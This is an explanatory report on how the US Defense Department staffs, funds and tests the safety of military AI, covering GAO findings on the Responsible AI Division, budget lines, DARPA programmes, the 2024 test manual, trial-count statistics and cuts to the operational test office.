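The department authorised ten Responsible AI posts at CDAO in 2023, including one for an AI ethicist, according to *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), an account of GAO's findings by the news site Bot Mutiny. Seven were still vacant in February 2026, and officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill them or add more while the office was restructuring after its move. Whatever its effect on delivery, the move has probably prolonged the shortage of people working on Responsible AI.

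There are 126 reported uses of AI for each of the three people (378 in total), but this ratio somewhat overstates their job because CDAO never meant to inspect every project. Under the 2022 Pathway, CDAO writes guidance and policy, while the armed services and defense agencies (the department's "components") do most of the work. One of the first tasks they completed was appointing or hiring a Responsible AI lead in each component. This arrangement still depends on a central office that can answer questions. Officials told GAO that better access to experts on the department's guidelines would help them, according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Alissa Czyz, who directed GAO's review, told NPR that three was "a very small number of folks" for such a large responsibility.

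The components were supposed to help one another through the Responsible AI Working Council, which dates from Hicks's memorandum of May 2021. An Army team that learned its classifier confused ambulances with troop carriers, for example, could use a council like this to warn an Air Force team with similar training pictures. The council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials from four components told GAO that during those months they ran into problems that "would have benefited from collaboration". The Joint Staff, which supports the country's most senior military officers, had trouble coordinating its share of the 2022 Pathway. The Air Force, which was building its own system for governing AI, found it hard to learn what other components were doing.

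The lapse began before the new administration took office and before CDAO's demotion, and the council started meeting again in the month of the move. CDAO officials attributed the lapse to competing work. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) lists a toolkit for generative AI and a government-wide effort on managing AI risk among the competing tasks, and both are also Responsible AI work. The lapse looks more like the result of a few people having too much to do than of indifference. The council still has no charter setting out its duties or how often it meets, and GAO warned that it could lapse again.

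The department cannot easily tell how many of the people it employs elsewhere know how to make AI safe, because it cannot count its AI specialists as a whole. In December 2023 GAO reported that the Pentagon had not fully defined its AI workforce and so could not say who belonged to it or which jobs needed AI skills. The Pentagon had described AI work roles and identified some occupations, such as computer scientist, in which people do AI work. But it had not marked the roles in its personnel databases, which is how it normally tracks a workforce, and had made nobody responsible for completing the work.

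GAO made three recommendations about this, and the department partly agreed. In August 2024 the department promised to mark the roles by September 2026, though it said it would need more money to finish that work, and it set March 2027 as the date for assigning responsibility. By September 2025 GAO had heard nothing further. GAO considered one of the three recommendations partly done because a new staffing plan matched the department's other plans more closely. In October 2026 GAO suggested that Congress consider ordering the department to act on GAO's earlier recommendations about AI staff and collaboration, which were still open that May.

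### A voluntary Toolkit and an unfinished plan

CDAO's main product for project teams is the Responsible AI Toolkit, which came out in 2023 as one of the results promised in the 2022 Pathway. It draws on existing AI ethics frameworks. Teams use it to identify where a project falls short of good practice or the AI Ethical Principles, improve the project, and track the changes. CDAO says on its *Responsible AI* web page that the Toolkit helps staff find and reduce risks at every stage of a product's life. A companion toolkit covers generative AI.

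A conscientious team working on the vehicle-spotting program might use this process to notice that nobody had collected pictures of ambulances, and to record that it had fixed the problem. But the process is voluntary, as the Inspector General noted, quoting CDAO, so a team can ignore the Toolkit without breaking any rule. Unlike the system safety standard, the process also can't require an official to accept the remaining risk.

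Some teams would struggle to use the Toolkit. A Marine Corps official told GAO that Responsible AI tools were not available on classified systems. Staff use those systems for much of the work on weapons and intelligence, including many of the projects in which a mistake could kill someone. An Air Force official said that some companies' proprietary models gave the service little view of their data, algorithms or other characteristics. No toolkit can solve that problem by itself, because a team can hardly record a gap in the training data, such as a lack of ambulances, if the supplier will not let anyone see the data.

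The Toolkit is finished, but the Pathway is not. According to CDAO's records, the department had completed 35 of the Pathway's 64 tasks, or about 55 per cent, by April 2026, almost four years after publishing it. Progress has been slow, but the department has done a fair amount considering how few people CDAO had and how often the department reorganised it.

The number of completed tasks is a limited measure of safety because it counts appointing a Responsible AI lead, which a component can do with a short memo, the same as a task that might take engineers years. An office that did all the easy tasks first could report 35 completed and have made very little difference to any system. A few difficult tasks on testing might matter more than the rest of the list. A better measure would be how much the work has changed projects, and GAO collected some evidence on that.

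### Ten projects

GAO surveyed ten components: the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force and Marine Corps; the Defense Intelligence Agency, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and the Defense Threat Reduction Agency; and the Special Operations and Cyber Commands. Each answered questions about one AI project between 12 June and 14 August 2025. The projects included automatic target recognition, which is close to what the vehicle-spotting program does, and agentic AI. EconoTimes and NPR report these answers:

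| Subject | Answers from the ten components |
|---|---|
| Requirements that match the Responsible AI tenets | Four said their project had none |
| Risks in operational use | Six had identified some; four had not |
| Continuous monitoring of outputs after deployment | Seven expected it; three did not know |
| Oversight bodies set out in guidance | Nine had established them or begun to |
| Oversight activities set out in guidance | Seven had taken steps to set them up |
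| At least one step on the governance tenet | All ten |

The answer about requirements is probably the most worrying, because developers build and test to them. If nothing in the requirements for the vehicle-spotting program reflects the tenets, its developers could deliver exactly what the military ordered without testing it on a single ambulance. Hicks had tried to prevent this in 2021 by making requirements one of the six tenets. (NPR's account of the answer is a little weaker. It reports that the four projects' requirements were not "aligned" with the tenets, which might leave room for a partial match.)

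The six components that had found risks may be in better shape than the four that had not. Those four may have had harmless projects, or they may not have looked very hard for risks, and a yes-or-no answer does not show which.

Czyz pointed out that some of the projects were at an early stage, which may explain why three respondents did not know about monitoring. But Hicks had called for live monitoring in her memorandum four years earlier, and it is usually easier to build in than to add later. Without monitoring, a unit that moves a program from the desert to a city might not learn that the program no longer works until it misidentifies something.

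Components had made more progress on oversight than on requirements. Nine had at least begun to create oversight bodies, and all ten had done something about governance. This fits Lewis's complaint fairly well, since setting up a committee is easier than changing what engineers have to build. A kinder explanation is that organisations decide who is in charge before they rewrite technical documents. The working council did not meet, which shows that an oversight body that exists in guidance may do very little.

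GAO warned against generalising from these ten cases to the whole department. They are under 3 per cent of the 378 projects that components had reported, and CDAO officials thought the real total was probably higher. The respondents were also describing work in their own organisations, which may have made them generous. The survey closed on the day Feinberg moved CDAO, so it describes the department before the restructuring, towards the end of the council's long gap. Five months later, the secretary ordered faster adoption in the 2026 AI strategy. Practice may have improved or worsened a good deal since the survey.

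CDAO's website promises that the department does not "develop or deploy AI capabilities" that are out of line with the AI Ethical Principles. Even a small survey could disprove such a universal claim, but this one does not quite do so. It asked about the 2021 tenets, which are broader than the principles, and a project might honour all five principles even though nobody wrote them into its requirements. Still, the promise is better read as an aspiration, because CDAO would have to know a great deal about each project to keep it. CDAO has three people to lead the work, offers a voluntary Toolkit that some teams cannot access, and is still asking components for a fuller list of the AI they use. Czyz also noted that the tenets come from a memo and are "not a department instruction".

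### Whether anyone has safety as their job

The department might need another safety office even if its Responsible AI Division were fully staffed. Responsible AI covers safety, but CDAO officials told GAO that the division's task was to accelerate the adoption of AI, both by building trust through rigorous assessment, testing and monitoring, and by streamlining policy and regulatory barriers. The first part of that task is safety work, so the same few people had to look for reasons to hold a project back while also removing obstacles to it.

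Trust is a risky goal for a safety office. People in the Georgia Tech experiment trusted a robot they had seen fail, so an operator's trust may be very weak evidence that a machine is safe. CDAO seems aware of the difference between trust and safety, since its website refers to "justified confidence" in AI. Justifying that confidence requires engineers with time to examine particular systems.

Two other branches of CDAO have a role in Responsible AI, though neither has the safety of AI systems as its main purpose. The Policy Branch uses "sandboxes", joint exercises with other agencies that compare a use of AI with existing policy and look for gaps, risks and problems with safety or performance. These exercises are mainly meant to improve policy, but they are the closest thing to a search for hazards in GAO's description of CDAO. The Capabilities and Development Branch plans to collect and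 share lessons from the use of Responsible AI tools, which could be valuable if components report their failures candidly.

The armed services have offices that work entirely on safety, including the Navy's ordnance safety office and the safety office at the Army's Aviation and Missile Command. The operational test office separately oversees whether weapons work under realistic conditions. These offices deal with every kind of weapon or aircraft, whereas CDAO's job is AI, with safety as one part of it. No office in GAO's account, or among the safety offices that the Navy and Army engineers describe, is responsible for AI safety across the whole department.

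There is a reasonable case for leaving safety work to the programmes that build the systems, because engineers can make a system safer only if they know it well. A central office at the Pentagon might only add another approval step. This is roughly the reasoning behind the Pathway, under which the components carry out most of the tasks.

Lewis argued the opposite about the Navy, that when many commands share a problem, none of them is responsible for it. The slow revision of the system safety standard somewhat supports this view. A senior official responsible for AI safety would at least have had a reason to check on the revision every month, though the new edition might not have come out any sooner, since much of the delay was procedural.

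GAO's latest recommendations are more modest. It wants CDAO to give the working council a charter that defines its duties and meeting schedule, and to address the Responsible AI Division's need for staff. The department agreed to both by email. A GAO representative told NPR that neither had been done by 22 October 2026, and the department did not answer when NPR asked for a date. Eight days is too short to judge its progress, but its record on GAO's 2023 advice about its AI workforce is not encouraging. Carrying out both recommendations in full would give the department a larger Responsible AI staff and a council that meets regularly, but no official whose main job is AI safety.

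## How much money goes to AI safety?

The Defense Department does not publish a figure for its spending on AI safety, and none of its research budget lines has that name. The closest is the line for Responsible AI. The department spent $8.9 million on it in fiscal 2025 and has requested nothing for it since. For fiscal 2026, the department requested $13.4 billion for autonomy and AI.

Comparing these two figures suggests that safety is less than a tenth of one per cent of the effort. This understates the share, because engineers and testers do much of the safety work under other budget headings. A better estimate could be anywhere from almost nothing to a quarter, depending on which headings are counted.

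### Why nobody can add it up

Suppose the contractor for the vehicle-spotting program spends three weeks collecting pictures of ambulances. This may be the most useful safety work anyone does on the program, but the contractor will probably bill it as software development. A test range might then fly the drone over parked ambulances and pay for the day out of its own budget. A research agency may have paid a university to work out how to find gaps in the data, such as the missing ambulances.

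Budget lines also change from year to year. The Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026) lists three Army research lines named for artificial intelligence and machine learning, worth $68.2 million in fiscal 2026. The fiscal 2027 request includes no money for any of them. The Army may have dropped the work or moved it to lines with other names, but the list doesn't show which. CDAO's main development line fell from $330.3 million to $14.1 million in one year. Much of that work probably moved, since HigherGov, a company that compiles federal budget data, describes a new $400 million line for data and AI platforms as a consolidation of earlier efforts.

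Some of the money is secret. Details of Project Maven, which uses AI to find objects in surveillance imagery, are classified. HigherGov notes that the department transferred part of the funding and responsibility for the project's budget line to the Navy and the Defense Intelligence Agency.

In March 2022, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that the Defense Department's nine AI strategies and plans did not fully describe the resources they would need or the risks of adopting AI. It also found that the department's inventory of AI projects left out classified ones. The department agreed in 2022 to all seven of GAO's recommendations, and by August 2026 GAO had closed six of them as implemented. The seventh is to issue guidance on which parts of the department are responsible for what. Officials expect to finish that guidance by April 2027.

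The closed recommendations did not produce a figure for safety spending. GAO closed the recommendation about strategies because the department's 2023 strategy included four principles from GAO's own accountability framework: data, governance, performance and monitoring. GAO didn't mention a full description of resources in its explanation. It closed another recommendation after the department gave the White House budget office a roadmap for capturing its AI investments. The roadmap should eventually make AI spending easier to count, but the department could complete it without counting safety spending separately.

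### What the Responsible AI line paid for

The department spent $12.4 million on the Responsible AI line in fiscal 2023 and $13.0 million in 2024, according to HigherGov's *Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO) Activities*. The $8.9 million for 2025 brings the three-year total to about $34 million.

CDAO spent the money mainly on tools, including the Responsible AI Toolkit and an online AI Assurance Portal. (Assurance means gathering evidence that a system will do what it should.) It also produced templates for data cards and model cards, short documents in which developers record what data they used and how well the model performs. A data card for the vehicle-spotting program, for example, could help developers notice that the training set had no ambulances. The same division supported red teaming of frontier models, in which testers attack a model to find its faults.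 Its staff also co-chaired a NATO working group on AI assurance and led a federal group on managing AI risk.

The Trump administration requested nothing for this line in fiscal 2026, but the Biden administration had already planned to shrink it. According to HigherGov, the department's fiscal 2024 budget, published in March 2023, requested $17.2 million and forecast a fall to $9.2 million in 2025 and $5.5 million in 2026. A falling budget would make some sense if CDAO expected to build the tools once and then maintain them, but less if the department expected to have many more AI systems to check.

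The work may have continued even though its budget line is empty. The department said it was consolidating its Responsible AI funding and handing some of the tools to other parts of CDAO. A likely destination is Alpha-1, a programme of AI tools and services for the whole department. HigherGov's *Alpha-1 Development Activities* lists test and evaluation tools and support for Responsible AI among the programme's planned work. The department spent $48.5 million on Alpha-1 in fiscal 2025, had $645.9 million for it in 2026 and has asked for almost $1.5 billion for 2027. The description gives no separate amount for Responsible AI, which could have more money than ever or almost none.

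CDAO has also paid for testing and monitoring through its main development line. Martin (2026), in *Breaking Down the DOD's Chief Digital & AI Office Budget for FY25*, lists several projects that count as safety work under any sensible definition:

- guidance on testing systems whose failure would have serious consequences, and on fitting AI into an operator's work;
- COBRRA, software that monitors models in use and detects when incoming data has drifted away from what they learned on;
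- JATIC, a set of shared tools for testing models, including their resistance to deliberate deception;
- studies of what test facilities the department lacks.

A tool like COBRRA might warn a unit that its program, trained in the desert, no longer works in a city. Martin's total for fiscal 2025 is $139.9 million, but it also covers sensors, navigation without GPS and the routine running of AI models. It is probably one portion of CDAO's main line, for which the department requested $371.8 million that year, according to HigherGov's *Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO)*. CDAO therefore probably spent between $9 million and $140 million on AI safety in fiscal 2025. The upper figure is high because it includes the other work, and the total almost certainly did not reach the billions.

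### DARPA's three programmes

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) has run at least three programmes directly concerned with AI safety or ethics. GARD developed defences against inputs designed to deceive machine-learning systems, a danger that Lewis and the Naval Postgraduate School team had both described. In SABER, DARPA wants specialist teams to attack AI-enabled battlefield systems to find out how they fail. ASIMOV researchers are developing ways to measure how well an autonomous system could follow human ethical norms in military situations, and how hard a given situation would make that.

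GARD has had the clearest practical result of the three, since CDAO built on it in JATIC. Research is meant to reach weapons testers this way, but it doesn't always. The defences may still not work well enough, because a shared tool for measuring a weakness doesn't fix it.

The department's list of research lines has no amounts for the three programmes, because it breaks DARPA's budget into broad themes. HigherGov's *Advanced Enabling Technologies* describes one line that combines AI with electronics, quantum science, photonics, materials and cyber security. That line was worth $337.5 million in fiscal 2026, out of about $4.8 billion for the whole agency. DARPA plainly did not spend all of it on AI safety, but even if it had, the sum would be 2.5 per cent of the request for autonomy and AI.

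### What the billions are for

The $13.4 billion was the first total the department had presented for autonomy and AI together, and most of it was for vehicles. CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Seeks $13.4 bn for AI and Autonomy FY 2026 Budget Request* (2025) reports $9.4 billion for aerial drones, $1.7 billion for autonomous vessels and $734 million for underwater systems. Only $200 million was specifically for "AI and automation", according to the news site MeriTalk. That can't be all the AI spending in the budget, because the department asked for $582.6 million for Alpha-1 alone in the same year.

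Congress funds individual budget lines, so no enacted total corresponds to the $13.4 billion. It funded fiscal 2026 through the annual defence appropriations act and a separate budget law passed in 2025. The Department of War's *FY 2026 DD 1414 Base for Reprogramming Actions* (2026) uses the appropriations act as its baseline. On the lines where request and funding can be compared, the department got roughly what it requested. Alpha-1 received more than requested, and the new platforms line received $387.2 million of the $402.8 million requested.

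For fiscal 2027 the department asked for far more, about $74 billion. The Department of War's *Budget Overview* (2026) requests $53.6 billion for "drone dominance" and $20.6 billion for other autonomous and remotely operated systems. Most of the drone dominance money would go to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which took over an earlier effort to buy thousands of cheap drones and received $225.9 million in fiscal 2026. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that only $1 billion of the group's requested money is in the base budget.

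The rest depends on Congress passing another special budget law. The Department of War requests $350 billion this way in its *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026), including $102.5 billion for "next generation technology and autonomy". It also requests $4.2 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, a programme that had never been funded before, according to the news site Defence Blog. None of this was law by 3 September 2026, when Gettinger's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026) noted that Congress had passed neither the annual defence policy bill nor the defence appropriations act.

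The 2027 total is more than five times the 2026 total, but the two are not strictly comparable because the 2027 figure includes counter-drone defences. The drone money is budgeted as research, but according to Task & Purpose it also covers training and upkeep. And a remotely operated aircraft may contain very little AI.

### The share under three definitions

The table compares three definitions of safety spending with the $13.4 billion, using the nearest year for which there is a figure.

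| What counts as AI safety | Amount | Share of $13.4 billion | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Responsible AI line | $8.9 million (2025, spent) | 0.07% | Leaves out most testing and all work inside weapons programmes |
| CDAO's testing, monitoring and Responsible AI projects | At most $139.9 million (2025, planned) | 1% | Includes sensors and routine operations |
| Five central budget lines for testing weapons | $3.3 billion (2026, enacted) | 25% | Covers weapons of every kind, with no figure for AI |

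The last definition is too broad to be a useful measure of spending on AI safety. More than half of the $3.3 billion is for new testing technology and methods. HigherGov's *Test & Evaluation Science & Technology* describes that line as a way to keep pace with new weapons in general, so the department might spend the money on, for example, a wind tunnel for hypersonic missiles. The 2027 request would raise the five lines to $5.4 billion, mostly because of the same technology line, but they would fall to 7 per cent of the much larger total for autonomy. The operational test office would get $112.4 million, a third of what it had in 2026.

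It is fairer to compare the Responsible AI line with other AI spending, excluding drones. In fiscal 2025 the department spent $398 million on the four research lines that name either CDAO or Alpha-1. The Responsible AI line was about 2 per cent of that. All the projects in Martin's list would come to at most roughly a third, a respectable share for an office whose main job is getting AI into use. On this evidence, CDAO did not neglect safety within its own budget. But that budget was tiny compared with what the department wanted to spend on autonomous machines, and the part labelled as safety disappeared as the rest grew.

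Safety's share of spending would be a poor measure of safety even if it were known accurately. If the department buys 10,000 identical drones, engineers need to analyse the design only once, so safety's share of the bill should fall as the order grows. Some of the best safety measures, such as using a vehicle-spotting program only to count traffic, cost nothing. A falling share would be more worrying if the department were buying many different systems or changing their software every month, because each new system or version needs its own safety evidence.

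### Did ethics get more money?

Lewis's criticism was more about effort and attention than budgets, and the public record does not support the stronger claim that ethics took money from safety. The department has no budget line for ethics either. The Defense Innovation Board's consultations must have cost something in travel and staff time, and CDAO authorised one post for an ethicist, but neither is likely to have been expensive.

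The Responsible AI line covers work that is useful for safety as well as ethics. In the fiscal 2024 request, the department justified the line as a way to put the AI Ethical Principles into practice. The tools it planned to buy included software for explaining a model's outputs, tracing its data and reducing bias. Only the last is mainly about fairness, and an engineer could use any of them to look for safety problems. Johnson (2025), the CDAO chief of Responsible AI who ran the programme, told an audience that it ensures AI systems do what they should and do not do what they shouldn't, which are both standard aims in system safety. Johnson's third aim was that the people who use the systems trust them.

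The department seems to have funded a modest amount of safety work under the label of ethics. This is evidence against Lewis's view, or at least against the idea that ethics and safety were competing for funds. Funding safety this way also created a risk, because money labeled as ethics spending is easier to cut when a new administration dislikes the label, even if most of it pays for testing tools.

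If the department had spent the same amount on ethics principles and on safety, it would have spent far too little on safety. A panel can write good principles in a few dozen meetings, but finding out whether a target-recognition program works in dust takes aircraft, a range, vehicles to use as targets and people to analyse the results.

### Paying for safety inside each programme

Defenders of the present arrangement could make a good argument that safety is part of building a system properly, so the money belongs with the people who build it. A separate safety budget might encourage a programme manager to treat hazards as someone else's problem. The military's system safety standard already leaves such spending decisions to the programme manager. If managers decide well, the department could be spending hundreds of millions of dollars on AI safety without any of it appearing as a separate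 budget line.

The reply is plausible for the vehicle-spotting programme's own hazards, but weaker for problems that many programmes share. No single manager has much reason to pay for research on how much training data is enough, or for new tables in the safety standard, because most of the benefit would go to others. GARD and JATIC needed central money for the same reason. Programmes may not be paying for work on their own hazards either. Four of the ten projects in GAO's survey had no requirements that matched the Responsible AI tenets, and contractors rarely do expensive work they haven't been asked to do.

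Auditors could test the reply without a new budget line by sampling AI programmes and reading the contracts to see whether they list safety tasks as priced items, such as Nagy's AI development plan with its tables of missing classes. They could also add up the hours engineers spent on hazards caused by the AI and the cost of test flights that examined them. The strongest evidence would be what managers did when a test went badly. If they usually found the money to collect more pictures and test again, the programmes are funding safety, whatever the budget line is called, but if they usually asked an official to sign off on the risk, they probably are not.

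## Who tests military AI, and can they keep up?

Contractors and the armed services do most of the testing of military AI. On larger programmes, the independent operational test office checks the test plans and writes its own assessment of the results. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that office to cut its staff by about half and end its contractor support. A year later GAO found that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle, some of it on weapons outside their expertise. Nobody has published a count of the AI programmes affected.

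### From prototype to full production

In developmental testing, engineers check prototypes against the contract's specifications and correct the design as they go. The manufacturer may do this itself. Operational testers then try the finished product under realistic conditions, and the law bars the manufacturer from taking part, according to *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops* by the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group. Live-fire testers measure how well a weapon destroys its target or survives an attack.

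| Who | Job in testing AI | What they can do about a bad result |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor | Tests prototypes during development | Redesign or retrain the system |
| Programme office | Gets data and access from the contractor; plans monitoring and retesting | Order fixes or delay the next step |
| Service test agency | Plans and runs operational tests | Report the faults |
| Under secretary for research and engineering | Reviews plans for developmental testing | Withhold approval of the plan, on the largest programmes |
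| CDAO | Issues guidance and helps to develop shared tools | Nothing directly |
| Operational test office | Approves operational test plans for programmes on its oversight list; assesses the results | Withhold approval of the plan; report the faults to the secretary and Congress |

(The department renamed CDAO the Super Intelligence Office in the autumn of 2026. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, traces the change to a presidential order that agencies call AI "super intelligence".)

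The operational test office has the most influence just before full production. By law, the department cannot decide to build more than a small first batch, often a tenth of the planned purchase, until the office's report reaches Congress. The report need not be favourable, according to POGO, and the secretary can go ahead even if it describes serious faults, as happened with the F-35 fighter. CBS News' *Layoffs loom at Pentagon-funded think tank* (2025) describes the law more broadly, as requiring the office's "signoff".

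The office can therefore delay a weapon and embarrass its sponsors, but it has no veto. William LaPlante, who ran weapons buying in the Biden administration, called it "the hammer" in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'*, because the services know that it will tell Congress if they test badly. The office has since lost some of that leverage. *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) reports that it took its annual reports off its public website in the summer of 2026.

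A checkpoint before full production also suits aircraft better than software. Copying the vehicle-spotting program costs almost nothing, and a unit could install a new version overnight. The useful checks are reviewing the test plan beforehand and monitoring the program's behaviour once units have it. For example, the test office might refuse to approve a plan with no flights over ambulances, but only if the program were on its oversight list.

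### What the manual requires

The main rules are in the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. They directly address the problem of the missing ambulance pictures. Developers use one set of data to train a model and another to tune it, and share a third with the testers. The testers must also have an independent set that the developers never see. This set must represent real operations and include both faulty inputs and examples unlike anything in the training data.

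This test set needs to stay secret because developers who know what is in it may train a model to pass the test, even unintentionally. A secret set would be the best chance of catching the fault in the vehicle-spotting program, but only if the test team thought to include ambulances.

Test plans must also include measures such as accuracy, precision and recall, which can differ widely for the same program. Suppose a program is tested on 990 troop carriers and 10 ambulances, and labels everything a troop carrier. Its accuracy is 99 per cent, and so is its precision for troop carriers, the share of its "troop carrier" labels that are correct. Its recall for troop carriers, the share of them that it finds, is 100 per cent. Only its recall for ambulances, which is zero, would show that the program is dangerous.

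The manual also requires testers to find out whether operators can predict what a system will do, notice when it has left the conditions it can handle, and react in time. Live-fire testers must try to deceive the AI or poison its data, which partly makes up for the fact that safety engineers tend to leave such attacks out of their hazard logs. Before a system enters service, the programme manager must decide which changes would trigger new tests. Testers are supposed to help units detect drift in the incoming data and return to an earlier version of the system if the current one goes wrong.

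These requirements are serious, and much closer to engineering than the AI Ethical Principles are. Oddly, the definition of system safety gives examples of accidents, mistakes or misuse that could harm "users, equipment, or other systems", but not civilians, although the department had added civilian harm to its system safety standard a year earlier. Testers could still consider harm to civilians, such as the people in the ambulance.

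A larger gap is that the manual does not apply to generative AI or to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its actions. The department said it would add them when test procedures matured. In July 2026, 19 months later, the Department of War's *DoW Manuals & Publications* still listed no amendment to the manual. The manual's procedures therefore do not cover the language models that staff use through GenAI.mil, or any agentic AI built on them.

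The Department of Defense published newer guidance for developmental testers in 2025, with the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* in February and the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* in September. The office behind both guidebooks says on its web page, *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, that the necessary methods and tools are "still emerging".

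### Measuring a principle

The 2024 manual requires each test plan to show that a system follows the five AI Ethical Principles. It refers testers to the Responsible AI Toolkit for specifics, but a tester who has to decide whether a targeting program is "equitable" needs more measurable criteria than the toolkit provides.

This is the central complaint about Responsible AI in *Safe and Effective* (2025), a study by Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank. Wallin wants the offices that write Responsible AI policy to work with engineers on "testable metrics" for each principle. He accepts that these metrics will differ by type of system, so he also suggests that testers share case studies. Over time, they could build the kind of common knowledge they already have about crewed aircraft.

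For the vehicle-spotting program, an equitable result might mean that it recognises a local charity's converted van as an ambulance about as often as it recognises a US military ambulance. A reliable result might mean that it misidentifies no more than one ambulance in 1,000, in daylight, from a stated height. People could argue about both standards, but a test could show whether the program met them.

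The manual already makes CDAO responsible for policy on how programmes define requirements that testers can check against the principles. CNAS is therefore asking the department to finish work that the department has assigned to CDAO. CDAO may find this difficult because it has three people working on Responsible AI.

The study looks at the whole life of a system, from design to use, and its summary argues from engineering practice without giving measurements of its own. Several of its other recommendations would make testing easier:

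- The department should identify AI systems by the features that make them hard to test, because broad definitions also catch old and well-understood software.
- Contracts should require suppliers to disclose where they have used AI, so that testers do not miss "hidden AI".
- Programmes should share simulation tools that somebody has already checked against reality.
- Developers, testers and operators should keep revising their measures together, since a good technical score may not mean good performance in the field.

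CNAS wants more caution, but it also proposes revising the safety rules for test ranges, partly because crashes of uncrewed vehicles endanger fewer people. This could let testers run more of the many trials that AI requires.

### How many trials are enough?

Suppose testers want to show that the program mistakes an ambulance for a troop carrier less than once in 1,000 encounters. If they run a series of independent trials and see no mistakes, they then have to work out how likely that result would be if the program actually made the mistake once in 1,000 encounters or more.

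If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. For 95 per cent confidence, testers need enough trials to bring that chance down to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p), or roughly 3 ÷ p

Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 trials, and ruling out 1 in 100 takes about 300. A single failure raises the number of trials needed by more than half. Molloy's figure of 255 million miles for driverless cars comes from much the same calculation.

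| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 46 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,742 |

Even a good program could fail such a test. One that makes a mistake once in 2,000 encounters, half the allowed rate, has only a 22 per cent chance of getting through 2,995 trials without a mistake. Testers who don't want to reject good programs must plan for more trials and allow a few failures.

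The trials also have to be independent. A drone that films one parked ambulance for two minutes may record 3,000 pictures, but these are closer to one trial than to 3,000 because the light, dust and vehicle hardly change. If testers could stage 20 distinct encounters a day, with an officer making the decision each time, 3,000 would take 150 days.

Recorded or simulated pictures are much cheaper, and a computer could sort thousands of them in minutes. The manual encourages simulation but requires testers to check it against reality. It also recommends methods that deliberately look for failures, such as feeding a program random or unexpected inputs. These methods may find a fault sooner than 3,000 ordinary trials would, but testers cannot use them to estimate a failure rate because the inputs are not a fair sample of what units will encounter.

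This evidence applies only to the conditions tested. Three thousand desert trials without a failure are weak evidence of how a system will perform in a city, where buildings can hide half of a vehicle. Testers would need six sets of trials, or about 18,000 in all, to make the same claim separately for desert, city and forest, by day and by night.

A model update can reset the count even if the conditions stay the same, because the trials measured a network that the unit no longer uses. According to the manual, developers can train a model several times on identical data and get a different model each time. Testers can rerun their saved pictures on the new version. But once developers learn which pictures caused mistakes and train on them, those pictures are no longer an independent test, and the testers need new ones. Live trials with an officer have to start again, unless engineers can make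 a good case that the update did not affect the relevant part.

Few programmes have the resources to do this for every update, so somebody has to decide which claims are worth proving, which old results still count and how much doubt is acceptable. These judgments require experienced people who do not work for the programme.

### The cut to the operational test office

Hegseth's order of 27 May 2025 cut the office from 94 employees to 30 civilians and 15 service members, according to Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon's testing-oversight office*. Other counts of the civilian staff before the cut are higher. GAO gives 126 authorised posts, of which 106 were filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). Hegseth said the office did redundant and non-essential work and the changes would save $300 million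 a year. That is about four-fifths of the office's budget of roughly $377 million.

Most of the saving must have come from contractors, since a few dozen salaries cost far less. The order ended the contractors' support within a week. Air & Space Forces Magazine puts their number at 100 to 200, many of them at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit research centre that also managed the office's test data.

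GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) describes how the changes affected the office's action officers, who each follow particular weapons. They said they had taken on more programmes, programmes in unfamiliar fields, or both. Reduced access to secure rooms made classified work harder. GAO accepts that the changes streamlined some processes, but finds that they limited how widely and deeply the office could oversee testing.

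Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats, cite GAO's briefing slides in a letter to Hegseth published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026). They note that losing the contractor left action officers without central test data for about two months. The testing office also lost the senior deputies whose rank had put it on a more equal footing with military leaders. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) adds that the office abolished its directorate for strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies, a likely home for AI expertise.

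The office regained some staff and had 45 authorised civilian posts by January 2026. Meanwhile, GAO found that the office's oversight list shrank from 265 programmes in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, after staying between 237 and 266 for four years. Some programmes left the list because they had finished testing, or because the department had cancelled or merged them. Others left because the office decided it no longer needed to watch them.

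Even with the shorter list, the work per person rose. There were about two programmes for each authorised civilian post before the order and almost four in January 2026, not counting the lost contractors. GAO has not identified a weapon that reached troops with a fault the old office would have caught. That is only mildly reassuring, because GAO warns of "undocumented shortfalls", which are by nature hard to find, and a year is short in weapons development.

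### How many AI programmes lost their overseer?

GAO's figures do not separate AI or autonomous programmes from the rest. POGO's *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk* finds that the number of programmes marked for operational testing on DOT&E's public lists fell from 251 in May 2025 to 152 in July. Anywhere from none to most of the 99 programmes dropped could be AI programmes. POGO's main example is an Army rifle with a computerised sight, which DOT&E dropped even though its own latest annual report had found the weapon unlikely to complete a 72-hour mission without a critical failure.

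Someone who knew which weapons contain AI could get the number by comparing the two lists, but the department does not have a complete record of where it uses AI.

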